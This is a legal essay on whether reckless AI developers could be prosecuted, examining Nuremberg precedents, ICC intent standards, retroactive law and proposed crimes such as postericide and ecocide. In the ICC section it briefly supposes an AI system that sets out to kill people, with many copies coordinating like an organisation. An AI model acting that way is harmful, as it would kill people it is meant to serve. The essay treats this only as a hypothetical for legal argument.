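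This is hard to reconcile with Weinbacher's conviction. The cases differ, since he had far more control over sales than the Farben board members did. But the Farben judges also said that where the evidence reasonably supported both guilt and innocence, they had to choose innocence. A court that applied this rule strictly to Weinbacher might well have acquitted him. Anyone who cites the Zyklon B case against AI executives is relying on a death sentence based partly on what a competent businessman must have known.

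The judges applied the same rule to a new typhus vaccine that Farben sent to SS doctors, who deliberately infected healthy prisoners to test it. Many died. The doctors' reports used the German word *Versuch*, which can mean an experiment or an ordinary test. The prosecutors said the word should have warned the company, while the defence said it suggested normal trials on patients who were already ill. The judges acquitted the managers, partly because Farben had stopped sending drugs to these doctors once it suspected them. An AI company could make a similar argument if it withdrew a system at the first sign of serious harm, but not if it recognised the warning signs and carried on.

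### Krupp and the fear of losing one's job

Alfried Krupp took over his family's arms company when his father Gustav became too ill to run it. The American judges acquitted him and his colleagues of charges of aggressive war and conspiracy, but convicted six of the twelve defendants of plunder and eleven of crimes involving forced labour.

These defendants also pleaded necessity, and the judges rejected the plea completely. They reasoned that a threat excuses a crime only if the person would not have committed it otherwise. The evidence showed that the Krupp company had an "ardent desire" for forced labour, so its managers wanted the same thing as the state. The judges also concluded that if the defendants had refused, in all likelihood Krupp would at worst have lost his plant and the others their posts. They considered this too small a harm to justify enslaving people.

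Russell explains the AI race by saying that investors would replace the head of any company that tried to disarm alone. Under the Krupp judges' standard, fear of losing that job would excuse very little. An executive who feared that a less careful rival would kill everyone would have a better plea, because that evil is at least as great as the risk the executive took. But the judges also required that there be no other adequate way out, and a prosecutor would ask why the executive had not stopped and campaigned for a law that bound the rivals too.

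The Krupp judges also insisted that guilt was personal. The prosecutors had to show that a defendant had taken part in the crime, or had directed or permitted it, not just that he was a director or an official of the company. The judges acquitted one man, Karl Pfirsch, on all counts.

### The doctors and consent

The Doctors' Trial looks like the most promising precedent for campaigners because it concerned people who imposed terrible risks on others without consent. Twenty of the 23 defendants were doctors or medical researchers. The charges were conspiracy, war crimes, crimes against humanity and membership of the SS. The experiments included freezing prisoners, infecting them with malaria and giving them only treated sea water to drink. Some of the accused had also helped to murder disabled patients.

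The Nuremberg Code comes from the judgment in this trial. Besides requiring consent, its ten rules say that the risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and that nobody should run an experiment if there is prior reason to believe it will kill or disable someone. The judges allowed a possible exception to this last rule if the experimenters were also subjects. AI developers would also be subjects, since a disaster that killed everyone would kill them too.

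The experimenters convicted at the doctors' trial had taken part in abusing particular prisoners, or had authority over those who did and let it continue. None of the specific findings against them mentioned the Nuremberg Code, according to a history of the trial from Washington Courts, the website of the state's judiciary. The race to superintelligence can be described as an experiment on eight billion people who never agreed to take part, but it differs from the doctors' crimes because AI developers are risking a disaster that they hope will never come.

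One of the acquittals is closer to the situation inside an AI company. Konrad Schaefer had developed a process that made sea water drinkable, but the air force thought it too bulky and expensive. A rival method was cheap but left the salt in the water. Schaefer had already reported that the rival method was dangerous when he attended a 1944 meeting where officials agreed to test it on concentration camp inmates. The judges acquitted him because he had neither voted for the experiments nor helped carry them out (Mazal Library, *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume II*).

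A safety researcher who warned the company about a system and had no part in building it could rely on Schaefer's case. That case would not protect a researcher who helped to train the system after giving the warning, and the warning would be evidence of what the researcher knew.

### Is it a crime to invent something dangerous?

The trials after 1945 sent nobody to prison for an invention. Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII* records that Walter Heerdt, the inventor of Zyklon B, appeared at the Farben trial as a witness, not a defendant. Gerhard Schrader, the Farben chemist who discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin, never stood trial. Prosecutors generally prosecuted people who had knowingly taken part in killing, enslaving or robbing others. The exceptions included the leaders convicted at the main trial of waging aggressive war, and one man in the Doctors' Trial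 convicted only of belonging to the SS.

No court had to decide whether such inventions were lawful, because nobody charged Heerdt or Schrader. Zyklon B was a useful pesticide that other people used for murder, whereas campaigners say that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be deadly without anyone misusing it. The trials contain no real equivalent to this, since every case involved human killers or slave drivers, and the court asked how much the defendant had known about them and done for them.

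The separate trial of Erhard Milch, a field marshal whom the Americans accused of sharing responsibility for medical experiments in the camps, came closest to applying a test of recklessness. The judges asked whether Milch had known beforehand that the experiments "might be excessive or inhuman", according to the Case Matrix Network, a group that collects material on international criminal law. That standard requires much less than certainty, and a developer who believes in a 10% risk would meet it. But the judges were asking about experiments that other people were carrying out on prisoners, and one judge also asked whether Milch had the power to prevent them. They acquitted him of that charge and sentenced him to life in prison over slave labour.

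A prosecutor could therefore use these trials to rebut most of the excuses an AI developer might offer, including that the company was responsible, that the technology had good uses, that a rival would have gone ahead anyway or that refusing would have meant losing their job. But the trials do not make taking the gamble a crime, so the prosecutor would need some other law that does.

The Farben judges also tried to avoid hindsight by asking how the situation had appeared, or should have appeared, to the defendants at the time. This would be very difficult after an AI catastrophe, because people would look back on the 10% risk as a certainty. A fair court would have to remember that the developer had expected, perhaps reasonably, that things would turn out fine.

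### Victors' justice

Critics have called Nuremberg victors' justice ever since, and several rules in its Charter support the criticism. The four victorious powers each appointed one judge and a deputy, and the defendants could not challenge these appointments or appeal the verdicts. The court could try only people who had acted for the Axis, the alliance led by Germany, Italy and Japan. Soviet judges therefore ruled on Germany's war of aggression against Poland, which the Soviet Union had also invaded. Soviet prosecutors also tried to blame Germany for the murder of thousands of Polish officers at Katyn, whom the Soviet secret police had killed. No Allied leader was tried for the bombing of Dresden or Hiroshima.

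American medicine had its own secrets. The lawyers in the Doctors' Trial compared their clients' work to experiments in other countries, especially the United States. At that time, as Aurey points out, American researchers were deliberately infecting Guatemalan prisoners with syphilis and other diseases without their consent. In Tuskegee, Alabama, researchers had for years been watching the course of syphilis in Black men whom they left untreated, and they went on until 1972. (Aurey writes that they infected the men, but the men already had the disease.)

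The punishments did not last, either. John McCloy, the American High Commissioner for Germany, freed Alfried Krupp within three years of the verdict and returned his property, according to History Hit's *8 Convicted Nazi War Criminals Who Got Off Easy*. The Farben managers were also out of prison by the early 1950s. One of them, Fritz ter Meer, convicted of plunder and crimes involving slave labour, became chairman of the supervisory board at Bayer, a successor company. By then the United States wanted West Germany as an ally against the Soviet Union.

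The United States gave immunity from prosecution to Shiro Ishii, who commanded Japan's Unit 731, and to his scientists in exchange for their data. The military unit had tested plague, cholera and other diseases on prisoners in occupied China. Aurey reports that the Soviet Union tried twelve Japanese servicemen at Khabarovsk in December 1949, six of them from Unit 731, and sentenced them to between three and 25 years in a labour camp. One defendant testified that at least 600 people a year had died in the unit's experiments. Many people in the West dismissed the trial as communist propaganda, though the experiments had happened.

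The United States also recruited Wernher von Braun and more than a hundred other German rocket engineers. They had developed the V-2, a missile that killed thousands of people in London, Antwerp and elsewhere. Concentration camp prisoners assembled it in tunnels under terrible conditions, and thousands of them died. Von Braun had visited the tunnels and knew about the prisoners. He later led the team that built the rocket for the Moon landings. The Americans sent Georg Rickhey, the general manager of the V-2 factory, back to Germany to face a military court in 1947, and it acquitted him.

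Governments might treat AI developers in the same way. After a disaster, the people who built the system could be the only ones who understood it, and every government would want them, to prevent another disaster or to get ahead of its rivals. Elmore could imagine offering developers who cooperate a bargain like the immunity for Unit 731, which gave the victims' families nothing. A tribunal could reduce the danger by making developers confess in public and by controlling the bargain, instead of leaving it to an army that wanted the technology.

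The usual reply to the charge of victors' justice is that selective justice does not make the convicted innocent. Krupp used slave labor, whether or not the Soviet Union did too. This reply seems right about guilt. Charles Wyzanski, an American judge, at first thought the trials set a "dangerous" precedent but had changed his mind by the end, according to Facing History's *Establishing the Nuremberg Tribunal*. The unfairness is a reason to prosecute more of the guilty and to choose judges with no stake in the result.

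Evidence that the prosecuting governments did the same thing can still affect the punishment. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, showed that the British and American navies had also practised unrestricted submarine warfare. The Nuremberg judges found that he had broken the rules of submarine warfare but did not count those breaches in his sentence, and he got ten years for other crimes. AI developers could make a similar argument if the governments trying them had funded the AI race, bought the models and refused to regulate them.

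## Is reckless AI development a crime against humanity under present law?

Reckless AI development is almost certainly not a crime against humanity under present law, even if it kills a large part of humanity. Such a crime would most naturally fall under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The ICC can try people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression.

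To give the prosecutor the strongest case, suppose the developer built the system, the outcome with a 10% chance happened, and enough people survived to hold a trial. The table shows what the prosecutor would have to prove. It draws on the International Criminal Court's published treaty text (2021) and its *Elements of Crimes* (2000), a guide for the court's judges.

| Element | What the prosecutor must prove | Does the developer fit? |
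|---|---|---|
| A listed act | Murder, extermination or one of nine other acts, such as enslavement or torture | Possibly, because people died |
| An attack on civilians | Many such acts, on a large scale or systematically, under a state's or organisation's policy to commit the attack | Very doubtful |
| Knowledge of the attack | The defendant knew the conduct was part of the attack, or intended it to be | No |
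| Intent and knowledge | The defendant meant to cause the deaths, or knew they would follow "in the ordinary course of events" | No |

### The act and the attack

Murder is the easiest act to argue. The prosecutor must show that the defendant killed someone, which the ICC treats as the same as causing a death. The defence would reply that the AI did the killing. The Rome Statute covers a defendant who commits a crime "through another person", but an AI is not a person in law. The prosecutor would therefore do better to treat the AI as a weapon the developer made and set off.

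The definition of extermination refers to conditions of life "calculated to bring about" the destruction of part of a population, which a reckless developer does not intend. The list of crimes against humanity ends with a catch-all for "other inhumane acts", but it covers only suffering inflicted intentionally. Endangering people is not on the list. Genocide is no easier to prove, because it requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group.

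The requirement of an attack on civilians is a bigger problem. The attack need not involve soldiers, and an AI catastrophe would be widespread. But a state or organisation must also have a policy of attacking civilians, which means it must "actively promote or encourage" the attack. An AI company might count as an organisation. In 2010, when ICC judges authorised an investigation into violence after an election in Kenya, two of the three held that a group need not resemble a state if it is capable of acts that violate basic human values. The third, Hans-Peter Kaul, thought this stretched crimes against humanity much too far. Even on the broader view, the company's policy would be to build and sell a product. Under a footnote in the *Elements of Crimes*, an organisation can sometimes carry out its policy by deliberately failing to act, but only if it consciously aims to encourage the attack,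 which a company that skips safety tests to beat a rival does not.

The prosecutor could perhaps name the AI itself as the attacker. A system that set out to kill people would have something like a policy, and thousands of copies working together might resemble an organisation. No court has considered this argument. Even if the judges accepted it, the developer would still have had to know about the attack, and he or she ordered the system built before any attack existed. The prosecutor would not need to prove that the developer knew every detail of a plan. At the start of an attack, it is enough that the defendant intended to further it, but the developer in the example did not intend this.

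A developer who wanted machines to replace humanity would face a much greater risk of conviction. If that person ran the company and the staff shared the aim, there could be intent, a policy and an attack. So present law may well cover an AI developer who sets out to kill, but it doesn't cover one who takes a terrible risk and hopes to avoid the harm.

### Why recklessness is not enough

In cases against Congolese militia leaders, the International Criminal Court settled what "intent and knowledge" means. Jean-Pierre Bemba's troops murdered, raped and robbed civilians in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003, and prosecutors accused him of committing these crimes jointly with others. In the court's *Decision Pursuant to Article 61(7)(a) and (b) of the Rome Statute* (2009), the judges had to decide whether Bemba would meet the requirement if he foresaw the crimes as a possibility and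 went ahead. Continental European lawyers call this state of mind *dolus eventualis*, and the judges treated it as equivalent to recklessness.

The judges decided that knowing a consequence may occur is not enough. Article 30 of the Rome Statute covers a person who knows that a consequence "will occur", and the judges pointed out that the drafters could have written "may occur". They read "will occur" as requiring "virtual certainty", meaning that the result will follow unless something unexpected prevents it. This is essentially the Model Penal Code's test for knowledge, and a 10% risk clearly fails both.

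The judges then checked the drafting history. A 1996 compilation of proposals for the treaty included a definition of recklessness, which stayed in later drafts until a working group deleted it at the Rome conference in 1998. Even that definition would have applied only to crimes for which the treaty specifically made recklessness sufficient. Because the governments considered including recklessness and decided against it, it is hard to argue that they merely forgot about people like the developer.

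The judges dropped the accusation that Bemba had committed the crimes jointly. They sent him to trial for failing to control his troops, for which a commander can be held responsible if he should have known what they were doing. The trial judges convicted him in 2016, but the appeal judges overturned the conviction in 2018.

In January 2007, at an early stage of the case against Thomas Lubanga, a different group of ICC judges had accepted *dolus eventualis*. They reasoned that if the risk was low, the defendant must have clearly or expressly accepted that the crime might result. A prosecutor could have made good use of this against an AI executive who estimated the risk at 10% in writing and then built the system. The executive would have answered that estimating a risk and hoping to escape it is different from accepting the result.

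The International Criminal Court's appeal judges ruled out this argument in 2014, when they held in the Lubanga appeal that Article 30 refers to events of which there is "virtual certainty". They upheld Lubanga's conviction and 14-year sentence for recruiting children under fifteen and using them in combat, according to the court's *The ICC Appeals Chamber confirms the verdict and the sentence* (2014).

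A prosecutor could try combining the risks of all the systems a developer planned to build. If a company intended to build 44 systems, each with an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or about 99%, which looks like virtual certainty. But the developer would say that the company planned to learn from each system and to stop if the danger didn't fall. Unless internal documents showed otherwise, a court would probably have to accept this.

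Other international courts have been less strict about intent. The International Criminal Court judges in Bemba's case quoted a 2003 judgment of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia against Milomir Stakić, a Bosnian Serb official. It held that a killing is intentional if the killer "reconciles himself" to the likelihood of death, and that "even conduct of minimal risk" can qualify if it shows manifest indifference to human life. The Rome Statute does not change international law outside the ICC, so governments that set up a new tribunal for AI could tell it to follow Stakić. This would be the prosecutor's best way to avoid Article 30's stricter standard, but the case would still lack an attack on civilians. In Stakić's town, people were running camps and shooting prisoners, so the court did not have to decide whether a product launch could count as an attack.

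Anand (2024), in *Of Code and Consequence*, finds a still broader basis for liability in another Yugoslav case, Duško Tadić's. Anand reads one passage to mean that merely installing and launching an AI system that commits genocide would make a person liable. But that passage concerns when a government controls an armed group, not whether an individual is guilty. Anand is more cautious when discussing Bemba's successful appeal, and worries that it may be excessive to expect AI developers to have complete control over their systems or foresee everything they do.

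### If everybody lives

The law of attempt doesn't help the prosecutor either. Under the Rome Statute, a person attempts a crime by taking a substantial step towards it and failing "because of circumstances independent of the person's intentions". A gunman who shoots at a crowd and misses fits this description, but a developer whose system turns out to be harmless does not, because the developer intended that outcome. The treaty also exempts anyone who completely and voluntarily gives up a criminal plan, so even a developer who had wanted a massacre could escape punishment for the attempt by stopping in time.

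The closest thing in the treaty to an endangerment offence is direct and public incitement to genocide, which is a crime even if nobody acts on it. Anand notes that no other international crime has a public incitement offence. Governments can therefore agree to punish a danger before anyone dies, but this offence applies to people who call for genocide. Some lawyers have proposed new international crimes for which recklessness would be enough, but the ICC cannot try anyone for them unless governments add them to the treaty.

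The race between companies would be as weak an excuse at the ICC as under the Krupp judges' standard. The Rome Statute excuses a person who acts necessarily and reasonably to avoid a threat of imminent death or serious bodily harm, as long as that person doesn't intend to cause a greater harm. The prosecutor would argue that a rival's unfinished AI was not an imminent threat, and would question how building a second dangerous system could make people safer.

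### Whom the ICC could try

The ICC tries only individual people, so it could not try OpenAI or Anthropic. A French-led proposal at the Rome conference would have let it try companies too. Anand reports that the proposal failed after a heated debate, partly because many countries' own laws did not hold companies criminally liable.

Normally, the ICC also has jurisdiction only if the conduct took place in a country that has accepted its jurisdiction or the accused is a citizen of one. The United States signed the treaty in 2000 but never ratified it, and China, Russia and India have not joined. An American executive who builds a system in California therefore seems to be beyond the court's jurisdiction. But Britain is a member, so the court's jurisdiction would cover work at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, whatever the nationality of the people doing it.

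A disaster that killed people around the world might also give the ICC jurisdiction over conduct in California. In 2018 its judges ruled that they could consider the expulsion of the Rohingya from Myanmar, which is not a member, because the victims had crossed into Bangladesh, which is, so part of the crime had happened on a member's territory. A prosecutor could similarly argue that a murder takes place partly where the victim dies, and that an AI that killed people everywhere would kill them in about 120 member states. This argument seems sound, but nobody has tested it on a company's product that was built lawfully in one country and killed people in another.

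The UN Security Council can also refer a case to the ICC without any such link. But the United States and China, where most of the companies in the AI race are based, can each veto a referral, as can Russia.

Getting custody of the accused would be harder still. The ICC doesn't hold trials in the defendant's absence and has no police force. A 2002 American law forbids handing over anyone in the United States to the court, and in 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on several of its judges and prosecutors. A catastrophe might change American minds, but it might equally make the government more protective of the few people who understood the system.

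Finally, the ICC cannot take a case that a country with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting. It can take the case if that country is only shielding the suspect, or if the country's courts have substantially collapsed and cannot handle it. The drafters were probably thinking of civil wars when they wrote the rule on collapsed courts, but it would also suit the aftermath of an AI disaster.

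### Using the ICC as a model

The ICC might be more useful to campaigners as a model. In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (February 2025), Pearce imagines that governments have agreed on a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI work, for example by capping the computing power anyone may use. Such a treaty would have to restrain companies and individual researchers, whereas treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons mostly restrain governments. Pearce regards the ICC as the leading example of an international body that enforces obligations on anyone other than a state.

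Pearce, a research officer in law at the Australian National University, would borrow several of its features. National courts would act first, backed by an international body. Countries would have to help each other with evidence and suspects, because the data centre, engineers and company might all be in different places. Pearce also wants to stop companies from doing forbidden work in a country with lax rules and profiting from it elsewhere. This would require some international oversight, because no single country can easily check what a company does in all the others.

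Pearce acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. The ICC prosecutes people, while an AI treaty would mainly bind companies. People may reasonably find genocide far more heinous than breaking a limit on AI development. The ICC is often criticized even in its intended role, and Pearce thinks governments are unlikely to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court at all. Pearce compares the penalty an AI treaty would need to the fine in the European Union's AI Act, which can reach €35 million for prohibited systems, or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover if that is more. Such a fine is much milder than the sentences at Nuremberg, but a ban set in advance would be easier to enforce than a charge of crimes against humanity.

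In response to the warnings of September 2026, Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, asked their profession for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI internationally. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, already belongs to a group that tried to get round stalled negotiations over cyberattacks by writing statements on how existing international law applies to such attacks. More than 100 experts signed each statement, and the group planned to turn to AI, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*. Although a similar statement on superintelligence could not create a crime, it could spell out what governments and companies already owe to people in other countries, and a developer who ignored it would find it harder to plead ignorance later.

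Governments are also negotiating a separate treaty on crimes against humanity. Countries that join would have to make these crimes punishable in their own courts, and either prosecute suspects or hand them over to a court that will. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly scheduled the negotiating conference for two sessions, in 2028 and 2029, and preparatory talks began in January 2026. The starting text is a draft that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2019. Its definition of the crimes closely follows the Rome Statute, including the requirements of an attack on civilians and a policy behind it.

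That draft has no equivalent of Article 30, which might leave national courts free to apply their own, looser definitions of intent. A conviction would still require that the developer knew of an attack on civilians. Governments could rewrite the definition before 2029 to cover reckless AI development, but they have spent years protecting the existing wording, and changing it for AI would invite other proposed changes. AI is moving fast enough that a treaty nobody can sign before 2029 may come too late.

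### Did Nuremberg overcome the rule against retroactive law?

Since present law doesn't cover the developer, a trial might depend on a law that governments pass after the disaster and apply to earlier acts. This would conflict with the legality principle, which forbids punishing people for acts that weren't crimes when they committed them.

Elmore argues that Nuremberg overcame this principle, *nullum crimen sine lege*. In her account, there was no precedent for punishing people who tried to exterminate a race, so nobody had a concept of crimes against humanity until the world invented one after the Holocaust. She writes that nobody has made "a race of killer machines" before either, and warns developers not to think this will save them.

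This is quite plausible as a prediction about an angry public, but it exaggerates how new the law was at Nuremberg. In 1915, Britain, France and Russia condemned the massacres of Armenians as crimes "against humanity and civilization" and promised to hold Ottoman officials personally responsible, though they never held an international trial. More importantly, murder was already a crime in Germany and in every country the Nazis occupied, although the Charter gave mass murder a new legal name and created a new court to try it.

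The Nuremberg judges gave their main answer to the legality objection when they dealt with aggressive war, where there was little existing law. They called the legality principle a rule of justice, not a limit on what sovereign states may do. Germany had signed a 1928 treaty renouncing war, so the judges reasoned that leaders who attacked their neighbours must have known they were doing wrong, and that letting them go would be more unjust than punishing them. The judges were more cautious about crimes against humanity. They would not apply the term to the persecution of German Jews before the war, however horrible, because the prosecutors had not proved its connection to a war of aggression.

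Similarly, the judges sentenced nobody to death solely for aggressive war, the newest crime. All twelve men they sentenced to death were guilty of war crimes, crimes against humanity or both. Rudolf Hess, convicted only of planning and waging aggressive war, got life in prison. The judges didn't explain this pattern as a concession to the legality principle.

The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought the judges should have been more honest. He argued in 1947 that the 1928 treaty made war unlawful for states but threatened no individual with punishment, so the Allies had made new law and applied it retroactively when they held individuals criminally responsible. He also objected that the victors had applied the rule only to the defeated, and he doubted that the judgment could serve as a precedent.

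Kelsen still thought the defendants should be punished. In his view, the rule against retroactive law exists because it is unfair to punish people who could not have known they were doing wrong. The Nazi leaders' wars were already illegal, even if no law made them a crime for individuals, and he thought punishing the people responsible mattered more than a rule with so many exceptions.

Elmore could use this argument, which is better than her own. She could say that a developer who publicly puts the chance of mass death at 10% knows that running the risk is wrong. But Kelsen's exception applied to acts that were already illegal. Building advanced AI is legal, and governments subsidise the work and buy the results. A developer could know that many people consider it immoral and still have no reason to think the law forbids it.

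### What has changed since 1946

Since the Nuremberg judgment, governments have written the principle into treaties. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that the United States ratified in 1992, bars convictions for acts that were not criminal under national or international law at the time, and penalties heavier than those that applied then. Countries may suspend some of the treaty's rights in an emergency, but not this one, even after an AI catastrophe. China has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

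The second paragraph of Article 15 accommodates Nuremberg by allowing a trial for an act that was criminal "according to the general principles of law recognized by the community of nations", even if no statute covered it. Elmore's trials would have to rely on this exception.

Articles 22 to 24 of the Rome Statute allow the ICC to convict someone only for conduct that was a crime within its jurisdiction when it took place. Judges may not extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and they must interpret any ambiguity in favour of the accused. A prosecutor therefore could not argue that the law on extermination should apply to building a superintelligence because the two are similar. If the law changes before the final judgment, the court must use the version more favourable to the defendant.

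American courts would be no more flexible, because the US Constitution forbids both Congress and the states to pass *ex post facto* laws. The Supreme Court explained in 1798 that this bars laws that criminalize an act that was innocent when done or increase the punishment for a crime already committed. These clauses don't bind a foreign or international tribunal, but the American government would have to hand over its own citizens to a court applying retroactive criminal law, which Congress may not pass.

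Surviving governments could ignore all of this, and terrified people might support them. In 1946 the judges could say that the legality principle did not clearly bind the victors. A court that set the principle aside today would break treaties that most of its founders had signed.

### Was it already a crime everywhere?

The answer then depends on whether the developer did something the world already treated as criminal, as it treated murder in 1945. Training an AI model does not qualify, because no legal tradition regards it as a crime and hundreds of companies do it openly.

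Laws against endangering people come closer to covering reckless AI development, but they differ so much between countries that it would be hard to derive a general principle of law from them and apply it to developers everywhere. New York and Pennsylvania have general offences of reckless endangerment. German law has no general offence but punishes particular dangerous acts, such as causing explosions. In France, prosecutors must show that the defendant deliberately broke a specific safety duty set by law or regulation, and there may be no such duty for superintelligence.

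Practically all legal systems do, however, punish killing people through gross carelessness, though they grade it differently and call it manslaughter, negligent homicide or something else. If a developer's system killed millions of people, a prosecutor could truthfully say that causing deaths by taking an outrageous risk was already a crime before the disaster. The defence would answer that governments had approved of the work and that no developer could have expected to go to prison for it.

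Official approval has not always protected people from conviction. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the convictions of three East German leaders over the deaths of people trying to escape across the border. The leaders argued that the state had wanted its border guarded in this way. The court replied that East Germany's own written law protected human life, and that men who had helped to create the practice could not use it as a defence. A court might say something similar to AI executives who had lobbied against regulation. The executives would have a stronger defence, though, because the East German leaders knew that guards were shooting people.

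Campaigners who want trials after a disaster would do better to demand a new court that applies existing criminal law than to demand a new crime. In 2000, for example, Scottish judges sat in the Netherlands to try two Libyans for bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, under the ordinary Scottish law of murder. The UN later set up a tribunal to try the killers of Rafic Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon, under Lebanese criminal law. A court for AI developers could apply the manslaughter law of the place where they worked or where the victims died. Prosecutors would have to prove what each defendant knew and caused, and under Article 15 the court could not impose a heavier sentence than that law allowed when the developer took the risk.

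## What new crimes of endangering humanity have been proposed?

Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several crimes that would fill parts of this gap, though none of the proposals is specifically about AI developers. In *Endangering Humanity*, McKinnon (2017) proposed a crime of "postericide" for people who recklessly put humanity at risk of near extinction. In 2021 the philosopher Émile Torres proposed "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity. A panel of twelve lawyers defined ecocide, the crime of devastating the environment, in the Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021).

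Two older drafts concern particular technologies. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) proposes a treaty against human cloning and inheritable genetic changes. *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (Meselson and Robinson, 2004) presents a treaty that would make it an international crime to develop biological or chemical weapons. The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological warfare that Meselson and Robinson directed, began drafting the treaty in 1996.

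The last column of the table applies each crime to the developer who accepts a 10% risk of disaster.

| Crime | Conduct | State of mind | Fate | Is the developer guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postericide | Conduct of a kind that could bring humanity close to extinction | Intent or recklessness | No government has taken it up | Probably |
| Omnicide | Destroying humanity | Intent | No government has taken it up | No |
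| Ecocide | "Unlawful or wanton" acts that endanger the environment | Knowing that severe damage is substantially likely | A proposal at the ICC; law in a few countries | Doubtful |
| Cloning and inheritable genetic change | Starting a pregnancy with a cloned or modified embryo | Intent to start the pregnancy | No treaty, but many national bans | No |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Developing, making, keeping or using them | Knowledge | Britain supported it, but no treaty followed | No |

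### Postericide

McKinnon, a political theorist, was thinking mainly of climate change, but she lists AI among the technologies that could go "horribly wrong". In one of her examples, an oil company funds an unproven scheme to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The scheme works for decades, until the company collapses in a financial crash, the spraying stops and temperatures soar. Nobody in the example wants people to die, but the crime McKinnon proposes doesn't require that intent. She defines it as intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity".

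She counts humanity as near extinction when a process is under way that will wipe people out if it continues, however many people are left. A tiny population might be quite safe if, for example, a benign AI managed its reproduction. A person commits postericide by doing the kind of thing that starts or worsens a process leading to extinction.

McKinnon models the crime on drunk driving. A driver over the alcohol limit commits a crime even on an empty road, and the prosecutor need not show that the trip endangered anyone. A developer charged with reckless endangerment in New York could defeat the charge by arguing that the company could never have built a superintelligence. That argument would matter much less if legislators had already classed the training of such systems as dangerous conduct.

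But legislators can set an alcohol limit by looking at how often drivers at each level kill people. They have no such statistics for human extinction, and would have to rely on expert judgment.

The developer looks reckless, but might not qualify under McKinnon's account, which describes reckless people as conscious that the danger they impose is impermissible. A developer who sincerely believed that a rival would build something worse could reply that the danger seemed permissible, even necessary. The Model Penal Code is stricter because it leaves the court to judge whether the risk was justifiable. A law of postericide should follow the Code here, because otherwise the most self-righteous developers would be the hardest to convict.

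### Omnicide

Torres argued that omnicide is distinct from both genocide and crimes against humanity. Torres also argued that it urgently needs its own treaty, because new technologies with peaceful uses could let many governments and private groups each destroy humanity on their own. Existing law has a gap, because someone who wants everybody dead may not care about the groups that genocide law protects.

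A developer who wants machines to replace humanity might commit omnicide, but one who hopes that everyone will survive does not, however high the risk. Prosecutors could already charge the first developer under existing law if the company shared that aim, so the crime of omnicide would be most useful against a fanatic working alone. Courts could only try people for attempting or preparing it.

### Ecocide

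Article 30's standard of near certainty protects reckless developers at the ICC. The ecocide panel considered that standard too narrow, so under its definition it is enough to know of a "substantial likelihood" that the act will severely damage the environment, even if it never does. The expected damage must also be widespread or last a long time.

The panel found several precedents for a crime of endangerment in international criminal law, although McKinnon had written that there were none. One is the war crime of launching an attack knowing that it will do clearly excessive damage to nature. A court can convict the attacker even if the damage never occurs, so the crime is a precedent for punishing people without waiting for harm. But the attacker must know that the damage "will" occur, so it is not a precedent for punishing people over a 10% risk.

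A prosecutor could argue that killing most of humanity counts as damaging the environment. The panel's definition of the environment includes the biosphere, severe damage includes "grave impacts on human life", and damage is widespread if a whole species, such as humans, suffers it. The defence would answer that an engineered virus that killed only people would leave the rest of nature unharmed, and probably better off. The defence would also benefit from the rule that ICC judges must resolve ambiguities in favour of the accused.

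The prosecutor would also have to persuade the judges that 10% is a substantial likelihood. The panel gave no figure, and at one point it described the conduct it was targeting as having a "high likelihood" of severe damage. Most people would call a 10% risk of a plane crash high, but they wouldn't ordinarily describe a 10% chance as a high likelihood.

Finally, the act must be unlawful or wanton. The panel decided that breaking national law could make an act unlawful, so a developer who broke a national ban on superintelligence would meet this condition. Without a ban, the prosecutor would have to prove that the act was wanton, meaning that the developer recklessly disregarded damage that would be "clearly excessive" compared with the expected social and economic benefits.

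### The drafts about weapons and embryos

Under the Harvard Sussex draft, a person commits an offence by knowingly developing, producing, stockpiling or using a biological or chemical weapon, or by ordering or helping anyone else to do so. Building a factory for such weapons is an offence too. Defendants could argue that they reasonably believed their conduct was not prohibited, but not that they were following a superior's orders. Countries would choose "appropriate penalties" to reflect the gravity of the crime, and the draft does not mention execution.

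The treaty's strength is that any country that joined would have to prosecute or extradite suspects found on its territory, whatever their nationality and wherever they had done the work. If France joined a similar treaty on AI, its police could arrest a Californian executive on holiday in Paris, even though the United States has not joined the ICC. Meselson and Robinson wrote that offenders would be "enemies of all humanity", a description that lawyers have traditionally used for pirates. This is close to what Miller means by "betrayers of our species", but the treaty would also define the crime and provide for a court to try it.

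The developer would not be guilty under this draft, because an AI system is not a biological weapon. A developer who knowingly helped a customer make a biological weapon would be guilty, much as Tesch was for supplying gas, but a general suspicion that some user might misuse the system does not count as knowledge.

The Netherlands presented the draft to a European Union working group in January 2002, and that November the British government said it was ready to see the idea taken forward. No treaty followed, but in 2004 the UN Security Council ordered all countries to pass laws barring terrorists and other private groups from making such weapons, and in 2017 the ICC's members agreed to make the use of biological weapons a war crime. Neither step made it an international crime for a government scientist to develop them.

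Annas and colleagues thought that cloning would lead to attempts to design better children, and eventually to a new "posthuman" species. They feared that this species might see ordinary humans as savages fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first. They therefore called cloning and inheritable genetic changes "crimes against humanity of a unique sort" and described an unaccountable genetic engineer as a potential bioterrorist.

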